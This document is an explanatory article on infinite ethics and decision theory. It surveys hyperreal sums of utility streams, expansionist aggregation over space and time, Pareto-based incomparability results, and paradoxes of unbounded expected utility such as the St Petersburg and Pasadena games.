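Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, and one hyperreal is greater than another if its entries are greater on a large set. If the set of odd positions is large, a equals 1 and b equals 0, and if the set of even positions is large, a equals 0 and b equals 1. Many collections meet the three conditions, but proving that any exist requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can specify one completely.

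Often the choice of ultrafilter makes no difference, because the first condition already determines the result. The sequence (1, 2, 3, …), which Ord calls ω, is greater than 1,000 because all but its first 1,000 entries are. The same reasoning shows that ω is greater than every real number, so ω is infinite and 1/ω is a positive infinitesimal.

### From running totals to values

Bostrom first considers reading a world's utilities directly as a hyperreal. This puts (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …), as it should. But (1, 3, 1, 1, …) differs from (1, 1, 1, …) in only one position, so both are the same number and the extra 2 units disappear. The remedy is to use the running totals instead:

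| Stream | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, …) | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| (2, 2, 2, …) | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| (0, 1, 1, …) | 0, 1, 2, … | ω − 1 |
| (2, 1, 1, …) | 2, 3, 4, … | ω + 1 |

In effect, we take the formula for the sum of the first n terms and replace n with ω. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + … becomes ω(ω + 1)/2. The convergent sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … becomes $1 - 2^{-\omega}$, which is infinitesimally less than its usual value of 1. Ord suggests rounding off such discrepancies where they are unwanted.

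The method satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity whichever ultrafilter is used. The arguments that show this for overtaking also work here, because they concern the running totals from some position onwards, and those positions form a large set. For example, (1, 0, 1, 1, …) has running totals 1, 1, 2, 3, …, which match those of (0, 1, 1, …) from the second position on, so it is also worth ω − 1.

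Pivato notes that the resulting ranking avoids both a "dictatorship of the present", which neglects the distant future, and a "dictatorship of the future", which neglects every finite stretch of time, as long-run averages do. A complete ranking still doesn't guarantee a best act. In a model of an exponentially growing economy, Pivato finds a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral". A similar problem arises if a fund doubles every period, can be spent only once, and yields utility equal to the amount spent. Waiting k periods yields $2^k$ units, so every spending date is worse than the next, and waiting forever yields nothing.

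### Delays, gaps and rearrangements

Delaying a stream by one period puts a zero at the front and moves every other entry one place later. The running total at position n becomes the original total at position n − 1, so it falls by exactly the original utility of period n. For (1, 1, 1, …), the loss is 1 unit. For (1, 2, 3, …), the loss is ω units, where ω is the hyperreal represented by the sequence (1, 2, 3, …). For (1, 1/2, 1/4, …), the loss is infinitesimal.

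An infinite loss from a delay of one period looks like a strong bias toward the present. Ord defends this ranking on the grounds that the Pareto principle requires it, because the delayed stream (0, 1, 2, 3, …) is also what we get by taking 1 unit away from every period of (1, 2, 3, …). A list of utilities doesn't show whether the stream was delayed or reduced.

Longer gaps have a greater effect on the total. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a civilisation could live forever on a finite supply of energy by alternating fixed periods of activity with ever longer periods of hibernation. If these grow exponentially, Ord calculates that the future has a value of around log ω, infinitely less than the ω of constant flourishing. Yet the inhabitants would notice no gaps, and a stream that counted only their waking periods would be (1, 1, 1, …), with value ω. So before we can calculate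 the total, we have to decide whether to count all time or only the time the inhabitants are awake.

Rearranging infinitely many entries can also change a hyperreal total, and the same is true of any theory that keeps strong Pareto. A weaker principle requires only that the ranking of two worlds stay the same when both undergo the same rearrangement. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) shows that no complete ranking satisfies both this principle and strong Pareto.

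No complete ranking can satisfy both the principle and strong Pareto. Let a and b be the two alternating streams from above. Exchanging periods 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns each stream into the other, so a complete ranking that respects the principle must rank them equally. Now suppose we raise period 2 of a from 0 to 1. The improved stream and b both have a 1 in that period, so we can leave it in place and exchange the odd periods with the remaining even ones. This again turns each stream into the other, so the improved stream must also rank equally with b, and therefore with a. But strong Pareto requires the improved stream to rank above a. Committing to one ultrafilter gives a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, so that ranking must depend on the order in which we list people or periods.

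### A total whose sign depends on the ultrafilter

The streams (1, 0, 3, 0, 5, 0, …) and (0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 6, …), which alternate in the lead forever, differ in value by

$$S = 1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + \dots$$

with running totals 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. At odd positions n the total is (n + 1)/2, and at even positions it is −n/2. If the ultrafilter counts the odd positions as large, S is ω/2 + 1/2. If it counts the even positions as large, S is −ω/2. Whether the first stream is infinitely better or infinitely worse depends on a choice that has nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

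Bostrom compares a world of zeros with (1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, …), whose running totals repeat 1, −1, 0. Its value is 1, −1 or 0, depending on the ultrafilter. He suggests that a supporter could welcome this, since our intuitions about such a pair are unsettled too. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, finds that suggestion fairly persuasive and calls Ord's approach a great start. But a reader's comment on the essay gives a more troublesome example:

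$$(1, -1, 2, -2, \dots) \quad\text{and}\quad (-1, 1, -2, 2, \dots)$$

The two streams have running totals 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, … and −1, 0, −2, 0, −3, 0, …. If the even positions are large, both streams are worth 0. Adding an empty period, with value 0, to the start of both moves the nonzero totals to the even positions, so the first stream is then worth ω more than the second. If the odd positions are large instead, the first stream is worth infinitely more before the empty period is added, and the two are equal afterwards.

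### Asserting only what holds on every ultrafilter

We could treat S as undefined, which leaves us no worse off than under the standard theory of sums. Or we could commit to one ultrafilter and accept the value it gives, even though nobody can fully specify it. Ord takes a middle position. He counts a claim as determinately true if it holds on every free ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. It is determinately true that S is infinite, that its size is less than ω, and that adding 7 to one of its terms raises it by 7, but it is indeterminate whether S is positive.

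On this reading, stream x is better than stream y exactly when x overtakes y. If x overtakes y, its running total is higher at all but finitely many positions, and these form a large set on every free ultrafilter. If x does not overtake y, there are infinitely many positions where its running total is not higher. Any infinite set of positions is large on some free ultrafilter, because it overlaps infinitely with every set that omits only finitely many positions. On that ultrafilter x is not better, so the claim that x is better is not determinately true.

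This also means that the limits on computing the overtaking order apply here in full. Committing to one ultrafilter would give an answer for every pair, and an agent that considers only computable streams with rational utilities could do this without the axiom of choice. It could go through a list of all the sets of positions that programs can recognise, counting a set as large if it has infinitely many positions in common with the intersection of the sets already counted as large. Otherwise, it would count the set's complement as large. But no computer can carry out this test in general. The results also depend on the order of the list. For example, if the odd numbers appear before the even numbers and nothing earlier settles the matter, S is positive.

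Ord raises the possibility of averaging over ultrafilters. If half of them made the odd positions large, the average value of S would be

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{\omega}{2} + \tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(-\tfrac{\omega}{2}\right) = \tfrac14$$

which is also the value that several older methods of summing divergent series give. But "half of all ultrafilters" has no agreed meaning, and he leaves the idea undeveloped.

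### What the numbers add

The determinate ranking is just the overtaking order, and Ord concedes that overtaking is simpler for anyone who only wants the ranking. Hyperreals also measure how far apart two streams are, and they can be combined with probabilities.

Bostrom's example is a choice between a certainty of (1, 3, 1, 1, …), worth ω + 2, and a gamble that gives (1, 1, 1, …) with probability p and (1, 4, 1, 1, …) otherwise. These are worth ω and ω + 3, so the gamble has the expected value

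$$p\,\omega + (1-p)(\omega + 3) = \omega + 3(1-p)$$

and is the better choice exactly when p is less than 1/3. Knowing only which stream is best, second best and worst would not give us this threshold.

We could get the same threshold by averaging the possible streams period by period and then applying the overtaking criterion. Ord accepts that his method is in this sense largely equivalent to comparing rates of growth, but replies that the same is true of irrational numbers. Instead of saying that a circle's area is πr², we could always talk about polygons whose areas approach it, but mathematics would be much harder. This is a good argument that the method is convenient, but it gives no independent reason to trust the method in cases where the overtaking criterion does not rank the options.

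### The St Petersburg game

For a gamble over whole-number utilities, Ord takes the utility levels 1, 2, 3, … in order and adds up each level's utility times its probability. In the St Petersburg game, with its prizes of 2, 4, 8, …, the running total up to level n is ⌊log₂ n⌋ (log₂ n rounded down), so the game is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋. Adding the contributions toss by toss instead gives a value of ω.

The two values differ by an infinite factor because the sums stop at different points. The sum up to level ω includes only prizes no larger than ω, which are reached within about log₂ ω tosses, while the sum up to toss ω includes prizes as large as $2^\omega$.

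Summing by level has an attractive property: a chance p of playing is worth exactly p times as much as the game. But it handles changes to the prizes badly. Doubling every prize moves the contributions to the levels 4, 8, 16, …, where each is 2, and the value comes out 2 units short of double. A smaller change does more damage. Add 1 unit to every prize, so that the game pays 3, 5, 9 and so on. Up to level 8, the original game has a running total of 3, while the improved game has

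$$\tfrac12\cdot 3 + \tfrac14\cdot 5 = 2.75$$

because the prize of 9 isn't counted yet. The improved game is behind at every power of two and ahead at every other level from 3 onwards. On an ultrafilter that makes the powers of two large, a game that pays 1 unit more however the coin lands is therefore infinitesimally worse.

Ord recognises that this way of summing doesn't properly respect multiplication of the prizes, and he proposes an alternative. He lines up the outcomes from worst to best along an interval from 0 to 1, gives each a width equal to its probability, and adds up the utility along the interval, stopping 1/ω short of the end. This again gives the St Petersburg game a value of about log₂ ω. Doubling the prizes now exactly doubles the value, and adding 1 to each prize raises it by almost exactly 1.

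However, the new method mishandles probabilities. If we have only a half chance of playing and otherwise get nothing, the game takes up only the upper half of the interval, so the same stopping point cuts it off one toss earlier. For example, stopping 1/8 short of the end values the full game at 3 units, so the half chance should be worth 1.5 units, but it gets only 1. This half-unit shortfall remains at every later stopping point, including 1/ω short of the end. Summing by toss avoids both problems, as long as we list the tosses in the same way for every gamble we compare. But then the value depends on how we label the outcomes as well as on the prizes and their probabilities.

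Under either of Ord's methods, the St Petersburg game is worth less than any positive real chance of an outcome worth ω. This breaks the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If A is a future worth ω, B is the St Petersburg game and C is nothing, only an infinitesimal chance of A could match B. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the axiom in their argument that rational agents maximise expected utility, and a commenter asked Ord what justifies taking expectations without it. Ord answered that the axiom is obviously false in these cases and that he expects a version of their theorem to survive with hyperreal values, but he did not supply one.

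The same arithmetic makes the theory fanatical, meaning that any positive real chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, outweighs every finite good. Ord doubts that the solution is to change how outcomes are valued. He would rather limit how much morality can demand, so that it is sometimes permissible to choose the worse option.

### Why stop at ω?

Besides the dependence on ultrafilters, Ord lists five difficulties with the method. Several of them concern where a sum or integral stops.

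- **The choice of ω.** Ord considers treating ω as a unit of measurement that we could choose freely, like the metal bar that once defined the metre. But the choice can change a ranking. If we stop at 2ω instead, the number of terms is even on every ultrafilter, and S is determinately −ω. If we stop at 2ω − 1, it is determinately +ω.
- **Spillover.** A sum up to ω includes terms at infinite positions, although the stream was supposed to have only finite ones. Stopping at ω/2 would also cover every finite position, and there is no smallest infinite hyperreal to stop at.
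- **The grid.** An integral over continuous time uses only the totals at whole-number times. If a running total returns to zero at each of these times and reaches ever higher peaks in between, its value is 0.
- **The choice of 1/ω.** When a function shoots up to infinity at some point, the integral has to stop just short of it, and stopping 1/ω away is as arbitrary as ω itself. In the St Petersburg game, stopping 2/ω short of certainty would cost 1 unit.
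- **Lack of closure.** The method sums real numbers and may produce an infinite hyperreal, but it has no rule for summing infinitely many of its own outputs.

The last problem arises whenever a theory adds across more than one dimension. A world with ω units of utility in every period should presumably be worth ω × ω = ω². But the stream (1, 3, 5, …) has running totals 1, 4, 9, …, so it is also worth ω², even though it is worse in every period. To fix this, Ord suggests expanding a finite region in all the dimensions at once, which requires choosing a shape and a starting point.

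### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Some critics of unbounded utility object that larger number systems do not resolve the contradictions that arise for gambles. The proofs of those contradictions use only a ranking of gambles and a few principles about it, so they apply whatever kind of number represents the ranking.

The St Petersburg game bears this out. Suppose some method, whichever it is, gives the game infinite value. Every possible prize is finite, so a new play minus a fee of 1 unit is better than any prize the first play could pay. If a gamble can't be better than something that beats all its possible results, the first play is no better than a new play minus 1 unit. But the two plays offer identical odds, so the fee makes the new play plainly worse.

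Lowering the value to something finite doesn't help, because a game cut off after enough tosses is already worth more. Ord also considers saying that no certain outcome can have an infinite value as small as log₂ ω, so that the game is worth more than every finite outcome and less than every infinite one. But some streams do have such values. One that gives 1 unit only at times 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is worth about √ω, and sparser streams are worth less. His best guess is that we have to give up the dominance principle for infinite gambles, which he considers a drawback of his approach.

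So the critics are right that, for gambles with infinitely many outcomes, hyperreal values don't let us keep all the principles that lead to the contradiction. For a gamble between finitely many infinite futures, such as Bostrom's, the expectation is an ordinary finite sum of hyperreals, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

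## Adding outward through space and time

Running totals and hyperreal sums both need a list of moments in a fixed order. Space has no such order, because no planet in an infinite universe comes first. In 1997 the philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing the total value of two worlds inside a bounded region, then expanding the region by a band of constant width in every direction. One world is better if its total becomes higher at some point and stays higher however far the region grows. Philosophers call this approach expansionism.

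Vallentyne and Kagan left open whether the region contains people, places or something else. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, applied the rule to positions in space and time. Let $V_A(x)$ be the value at position x in world A. World A is better than world B if, for every starting point P, there is some radius $r_0$ such that

$$\sum_{x:\ d(x,P)\le r} \big(V_A(x) - V_B(x)\big) > 0$$

for all r greater than $r_0$. If the sum is eventually 0 from every P, the worlds are equally good.

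In a simple example, planets lie one light year apart on an endless line, numbered …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Each planet's population is worth 1 unit if it survives. In world A a plague kills everyone on the even-numbered planets, and in world B it kills everyone on planets numbered with multiples of 5. Within 10 light years of planet 0 there are 21 planets, of which 10 survive in A and 16 in B. Within 100 light years, 100 survive in A and 160 in B. B is better because its lead keeps growing with distance, and starting from a different planet changes these counts by only a few.

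The rule also ranks rescuing five people above rescuing one, because everything else in the universe cancels out and leaves a lead of 4. If all the value lies in one place at successive times, one world is better exactly when it overtakes the other.

### Where the region starts and what shape it has

Now suppose that in world R every planet to the right of planet 0 has value 1, and in world L every planet to the left does. All other values are 0. Regions centred on planet 0 always contain equal totals. But a region that extends 10 light years from planet 3 covers planets −7 to 13, so R leads by 6, as it does in every larger region centred there. L leads by 6 in regions of the same sizes centred on planet −3. Since Wilkinson's rule requires the same result from every starting point, it leaves R and L unranked.

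R would win from every starting point if regions grew twice as fast to the right as to the left, and L would if they grew twice as fast to the left. Requiring uniform growth excludes both options but doesn't determine the region's shape.

Suppose a colony can stay on its home planet and produce 5 units of value a year, or travel away at almost the speed of light and produce 6 units a year, as measured at home. Both options can be plotted on a chart with years on one axis and light years on the other. A circle of radius 100 contains 100 years at home, worth 500 units, but only 70 years of travel, worth 420, because the ship moves through space as well as time. A square that extends 100 units in each direction contains 100 years of either life, so travelling is worth 600 units and staying is worth 500. The two shapes give opposite rankings, whichever starting point is used.

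Wilkinson restricts the choice with conditions on distance. Any two positions must have a distance between them, a bounded region must stay bounded as it grows, and distance must increase with separation in space and in time. If rotating a region must also leave it unchanged, only circles and their higher-dimensional equivalents are allowed. But what counts as a circle on the chart depends on how many years we treat as equal to a light year. If a light year counts as a tenth of a year, the circle of radius 100 contains 99 years of travel, and the ship is again the better option.

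### The sphere of suffering

Adding by times can favour a world that is worse for every individual, as with the immortals who become permanently sad one after another. In the original version of that example, from Cain's *Infinite utility* (1995), a sphere of suffering expands forever through an infinite universe. Suppose the inhabitants are immortal and evenly spread, with +1 a year outside the sphere and −1 inside it. The sphere eventually reaches everybody, so the opposite world, where a sphere of happiness expands through a suffering population, is better for each person even though it looks worse at every date.

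Letting the region grow through space as well as time does not remove the conflict. If a light year counts as one year, a sphere expanding at the speed of light fills only about 18 per cent of a large region centred on its beginning (ignoring the time before that), and a slower sphere fills less. The expansionist rule therefore ranks the sphere of suffering above the sphere of happiness. If a light year counts as ten years, the fastest sphere fills about 87 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Adding person by person ranks the sphere of happiness higher however many years a light year counts as.

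### What follows from counting people

We could conclude that people are the right units and apply strong Pareto to them. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, defends this principle but shows that it comes at a high price. She combines it with three other assumptions:

- "At least as good as" is transitive.
- The ranking of two worlds depends only on their qualitative features, so it stays the same if different people occupy the same roles in both.
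- The people in a pair of worlds could have occupied each other's roles.

Suppose again that worlds R and L have one person on each planet, ignoring planet 0. A second pair of worlds, R\* and L\*, look exactly like R and L but have the people in different places. Everyone on the left moves to the right, and everyone on the right except one person moves to the left. Each side has infinitely many planets, so everyone fits.

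| People | R | L | R\* | L\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone from the left | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One person from the right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else from the right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

R\* is better than L, because the one person who stayed on the right gains and nobody loses. R is better than L\* for the same reason. Suppose L were at least as good as R. Then L\* would be at least as good as R\*, since the two pairs differ only in who lives where. So R is better than L\*, which would be at least as good as R\*, which is better than L, which would be at least as good as R. That would make R better than itself, which is impossible. The same argument with one person left behind on the left shows that R isn't at least as good as L. So neither world is better, and they aren't equally good.

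This conclusion may seem acceptable for R and L, but the argument also applies to the two plagues if the people who fare the same in both worlds stay where they are. It applies even if one plague strikes every second planet and the other every 99th, because it requires only that infinitely many people do better in each world than in the other. Askell accepts the incomparability and argues that it creates puzzles for both consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

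*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) finds that, given some background assumptions, accepting any incomparability, finite or infinite, means giving up at least one of two principles about gambles. One is that a gamble can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The other is that a gamble is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

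### Places as the units of value

Wilkinson concludes that we should add value over places. A moral theory has to imply that the plague that strikes every second planet is bad, and it can if it adds value over places, because deaths are more densely packed when the plague strikes. He argues that this is still impartial because it satisfies finite anonymity.

In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith objects that expansionism gives weight to changes that make no difference to anyone. He imagines an infinite line of planets, each a utopia that never interacts with the others. Pulling them all slightly closer together would count as an enormous improvement, enough to justify adding any finite number of dystopias, even though nobody in the utopias would gain anything and the people in the dystopias would have terrible lives. If the utopias start out one light year apart and we reduce the gaps by 1 per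 cent, the number within 50,000 light years rises from 100,000 to about 101,000. The extra thousand would outweigh 1,000 dystopias that are as bad as the utopias are good, and a larger region would gain enough utopias to outweigh more.

This objection is hard to answer because the value of density is what allows expansionism to condemn the worse plague. Wilkinson accepts that it may sometimes be better not to make people better off, but defends expansionism by arguing that the alternatives are worse.

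### Small changes to an endless future

Even when it counts places, the rule can fail to rank ordinary choices. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a queen establishes an annual holiday that will continue forever and is worth 1 unit each time. She can choose an early date or a date half a year later, which would make the first holiday worth 1.01. The later date's running total is first 1 unit behind the earlier date's, then 0.01 ahead, then 0.99 behind, and it alternates between the last two forever, so neither date stays ahead.

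Wilkinson solves this by weighting each lead by its size and by how much the region grows while the lead lasts. This amounts to adding up the area under a graph of the lead. The late date loses about 0.49 units of area a year, so the early date is better.

The area rule fails to settle two other cases that Wilkinson thinks it settles. In the first, a family that celebrates Christmas every year forever can move to a new address, which changes nothing except the location. A region centred on the old address reaches each celebration there slightly before it would reach the same celebration at the new address. If the addresses are a distance $s$ apart, the delay for the $n$th Christmas is about $s^2/(2n)$. These delays add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the old address comes out ahead by an infinite area. Centring the region on the new address reverses the result. The rule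 therefore can't rank moving against staying, although the move plainly makes no difference.

In the second case, Rita can finish a paper that will save k lives, or watch television. Either choice will affect who meets whom, when children are conceived and so on, with random consequences forever. The lead starts at k and then follows a random walk, which keeps returning to zero however large k is. Wilkinson points out that the area under the walk is almost certain to leave any finite bounds, and infers that one world must win. But the area can leave those bounds in both directions, because the walk makes ever larger excursions to each side and later ones outweigh everything before them. The area therefore keeps changing sign. Wilkinson's *Chaos, add infinitum* defends a way of comparing infinite worlds that differ by chaotic effects, though he admits that it has "peculiar implications".

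### Observers in motion

Relativity makes it harder to choose regions, because observers in relative motion disagree about distances and durations. In *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* (2024), Wilkinson imagines a planet called Erid, where happy lives will begin at regular intervals forever. A visiting spacecraft would set the planet moving without affecting anyone's welfare. The undisturbed future comes out better if the circles are drawn by observers at rest relative to the undisturbed planet, while the moving future comes out better if they are drawn by observers travelling with the moving planet. This disagreement is a problem because the value of a future surely doesn't depend on how fast its evaluator is travelling.

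All observers do agree on the spacetime interval, which in one dimension of space is

$$s^2 = \Delta x^2 - \Delta t^2$$

with distance in light years and time in years. Wilkinson therefore builds each region from the positions whose $|s^2|$ from the starting point is below some limit. These regions extend endlessly along the paths of light, so they can contain infinite value. He avoids this by starting in the agent's past, which leaves only a finite part of each region where the agent can affect anything. On his revised rule, a single starting point is enough to establish a ranking if no other starting point supports a conflicting one.

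Wilkinson concludes that the two futures of Erid are equally good, but the revised rule leaves them unranked. Different starting points still put different futures ahead. Suppose one life begins each year by Erid's own clocks, and the moving planet travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light. If we start on the undisturbed planet three years before the visit, the nth life has $|s^2| = (n+3)^2$ in the undisturbed future and $(n+1)(n+9)$ in the moving one. The second number is always larger, so the region reaches each undisturbed life before its counterpart, and from the fourth life onwards the undisturbed future stays at least one life ahead. If we instead extend the moving planet's path three years back and start there, the moving future stays ahead.

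### Acting on the rule

An agent that doesn't know what its acts will lead to has to rank gambles over worlds. According to *Infinite aggregation and risk* (Wilkinson 2020), the only existing method is to calculate the expected value at each position and compare acts by these expectations, as Arntzenius, Bostrom and Meacham separately proposed. In Rita's case, the random effects have an expected value of zero everywhere, which leaves only the k lives, so she should finish the paper. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, similarly argue that an agent can reason as if only a finite part of the world existed, provided its predictable effects stay within that part.

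This may cover everything people can cause. Wilkinson notes that, under the inflationary theory of cosmology, the universe may be infinite even though our acts can affect only a finite part of it.

An agent whose predictable effects have no limit can still use the rule when one act does good much more densely than another, as with the two plagues. But the rule gives the agent no ranking of acts that differ only in the direction value spreads, as with R and L. Because the rule includes overtaking as a special case, no program can settle every comparison, even one allowed to keep revising its answers.

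An agent that adds up the expected value at each position can also reject an act that is sure to make the world better. Suppose somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip k, an act does $2^k$ units of harm on planet k and $2^k + 1$ units of good on planet k + 1. The act is certain to do 1 unit more good than harm. But its expected effects on planets 1, 2, 3, 4, … are −1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and their running total is always below zero, so the agent would turn it down.

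## Expected value when outcomes have no upper limit

Gambles like this last one can produce the same result in a finite world, without the infinite line of planets, as long as the possible outcomes have no upper limit. However the coin lands, the act has a finite outcome. But each possible number of flips contributes 1 unit to the expected harm and slightly more than 1 to the expected good, so both are infinite.

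The simplest example is the St Petersburg game, whose prizes are 2, 4, 8, and so on. Expected value ranks the game equal to a 50% chance of playing it, because both have infinite expectations. Another argument reaches the same equality without using infinite numbers, so replacing ∞ with finer infinite numbers may not be enough to separate the two.

Suppose a player has just won 8 units and may trade them for a 50% chance of playing a new game. If the new game stopped after 17 flips, its expected value would be 17, so a 50% chance of playing it would be worth 8.5. The full game is worth even more, so the player should trade. The same is true of any other win, because a game with enough flips would make the 50% chance worth more than the win. But if the player would trade after seeing any result, there seems to be no reason to wait for the result. A 50% chance of playing is then at least as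 good as playing for certain, and the same argument applies to a one-in-a-million chance.

This happens because the unplayed game looks better than every result it could have. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that the game therefore has no fair price. It is worth more than n units for every n, since a version that stopped after n flips would already be worth n. But anything worth more than every finite number of units, such as true love, is worth more than the game, because keeping it is sure to turn out better than swapping it for a finite prize. So every possible price is either too low or too high. A bet that pays a dollar if a die lands on six may also have no exact price in coins, but a mint could fix that by making a coin worth a sixth of a dollar. No new outcome or new kind of number could give the St Petersburg game a fair price, because by the same argument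 it would also be worth more or less than the game.

### The Pasadena game

The St Petersburg game at least has an infinite expected value. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, described a game that has none. In their Pasadena game, somebody again flips a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on flip n, the player receives $2^n/n$ units when n is odd and loses $2^n/n$ units when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

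$$\tfrac12\cdot 2-\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac83-\tfrac1{16}\cdot 4+\dots = 1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\dots$$

This series converges only conditionally. Its terms add up to about 0.693 in this order, but reordering them, which doesn't change the game, can make the total any number, or plus or minus infinity.

Nover and Hájek argue that no order of the outcomes is privileged. The flips seem to provide a natural order, but a wheel with sectors covering 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its rim could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, and no sector of a wheel comes first. Leaving the value undefined is awkward too, because a theory that relies on expected values then can't compare the Pasadena game with the Altadena game, which pays 1 unit more however the coin lands. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2006) later suggested that further axioms about preferences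 might settle what the Pasadena game is worth.

In 2008 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposed judging a game by its average payoff over many plays. With an ordinary gamble, this average settles at the expected value. In the Pasadena game it never settles, and with probability 1 it will eventually rise above any given number and fall below any other. But after any one large number of plays, the average is very likely to be close to 0.693. Easwaran calls this number the game's weak expectation, meaning that for any margin of error, the probability that the average over n plays misses it by more than that margin shrinks to zero as n grows. Anyone who repeatedly pays more than this to play will very probably end up behind, so Easwaran takes the weak expectation as a guide to a single play as well. The Altadena game's weak expectation is 1 unit higher than the Pasadena game's, and any game that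 has an ordinary expected value has a weak expectation equal to it.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object to the words "very probably". The rule ignores a small probability that the average ends up far away, but the extreme payoffs that make the game hard to value are all improbable. If we may ignore some small probabilities, we could just as well ignore only those of large losses, which makes the expected value infinite, or only those of large gains, which makes it minus infinity. We could insist on treating gains and losses evenly, but that is the same kind of choice as picking an order of addition. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, describes a modified Pasadena game for which the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

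Many gambles have no weak expectation. The average payoff of N plays of the St Petersburg game typically grows without limit, like $\log_2 N$. If the same prizes alternate in sign (2, −4, 8, −16, …), the average doesn't converge in probability to any number either.

### A gamble that is better than itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the St Petersburg paradox is not strictly a paradox, because nobody derives a contradiction from it. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did derive one, from assumptions about preferences alone. He did not assume that utilities are numbers, that an agent can compare every pair of gambles, or even that preferences are transitive. He needed only three things:

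- **Antisymmetry.** Two gambles are never each better than the other.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There are outcomes $X_0, X_1, X_2, X_4, X_8, \dots$ such that half a chance of $X_1$, with $X_0$ otherwise, is better than $X_0$. Half a chance of $X_2$, with $X_0$ otherwise, is better than $X_1$ for certain, half a chance of $X_4$ is better than $X_2$ for certain, and so on.
- **Dominance.** If we replace every part of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble becomes better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

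For example, if someone values each extra year of happy life equally, $X_0$ could be no extra years and the other outcomes could be 1, 3, 9, 27, … extra years. The proof takes four steps.

1. Consider the gamble

$$X = \tfrac12X_0+\tfrac14X_1+\tfrac18X_2+\tfrac1{16}X_4+\dots$$

where each fraction is the probability of the outcome next to it.

2. Replace $X_0$ with half a chance of $X_1$, replace $X_1$ with half a chance of $X_2$, replace $X_2$ with half a chance of $X_4$, and so on, always with $X_0$ as the alternative. By the second assumption, each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance

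$$X < \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12X_0+\tfrac12X_1\right)+\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12X_0+\tfrac12X_2\right)+\tfrac18\left(\tfrac12X_0+\tfrac12X_4\right)+\dots$$

3. Add up the probabilities on the right. The outcome $X_0$ gets 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The outcome $X_1$ appears only in the first bracket and gets 1/4. Similarly, $X_2$ gets 1/8 and $X_4$ gets 1/16.

4. These are the probabilities in X. The improved gamble is therefore X itself, and X is better than X, which contradicts antisymmetry.

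The prizes don't have to double. Suppose that it is always worth risking the current prize for a 99 per cent chance of the next one, with $X_0$ otherwise. If the k-th prize has probability $0.01\times0.99^k$, counting $X_0$ as prize 0, the same replacements again return the original gamble. (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas base a dilemma about tiny probabilities on a similar chain of trades.)

The gamble over years of life has an infinite expected value, so we could block the proof at step 1 by admitting only gambles whose expected value is finite. This is less arbitrary than it may sound, because mixing two such gambles, or conditioning one on an event of positive probability, always gives another, and the standard axioms of expected utility need little more. Only an infinite mixture of permitted gambles can produce one that is not permitted. *Utility need not be bounded* similarly revises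 the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utilities and the better-behaved infinite games. But the St Petersburg and Pasadena games are then left unranked, as are improved versions that pay 1 unit more in every case.

Christiano answers that our actual uncertainty may already have this form. An agent that declines to play a game still can't avoid being uncertain about how large the world is or how long civilisation will last. Every possibility may be finite while the average is infinite, as can happen with an unknown yearly risk of extinction.

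Cosmology provides another example. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, considers a prior on which, if the universe is finite, every value of its curvature between zero and some maximum is equally likely. Low curvature means a large universe, and the probability that the volume exceeds V falls in proportion to $V^{-2/3}$. Making V a thousand times larger divides the probability by only 100, so ever larger universes contribute ever more to the expected volume, which is infinite. If the average welfare in a universe may be either positive or negative, and doesn't shrink as universes get larger, the expected total welfare is undefined for the same reason as in the Pasadena game. The problem arises even if we give a prior like this only a small share of our credence, since a small fraction of an infinite expectation is still infinite.

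However, an agent needs to know how much difference its acts make, and this difference can have a finite expected value even when the total doesn't. People in distant galaxies, for example, add to the total but not to the difference, because they will fare the same whatever we do here. But Christiano reports that he had the same problem with differences when he tried to estimate the value of speeding up technological progress. With utility proportional to population, he couldn't find any reasonable way to get coherent answers. This shows that the problem comes up in practice, though not that it is unavoidable.

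A stricter reply allows each gamble only finitely many possible outcomes. This blocks Christiano's proof, but it also leaves many harmless gambles unranked. For example, a game that pays 1 unit per flip until the coin lands heads has infinitely many possible outcomes but an expected value of only 2 units. Christiano also doubts that the restriction leaves room for unbounded utility, because if only finitely many outcomes are possible, one of them is the best. Utility could still be unbounded if each choice had its own finite list of outcomes and there were infinitely many possible choices. But parents who decide how to raise a child influence how the child will act in every situation it might face, so their decision has the outcomes on all of those lists.

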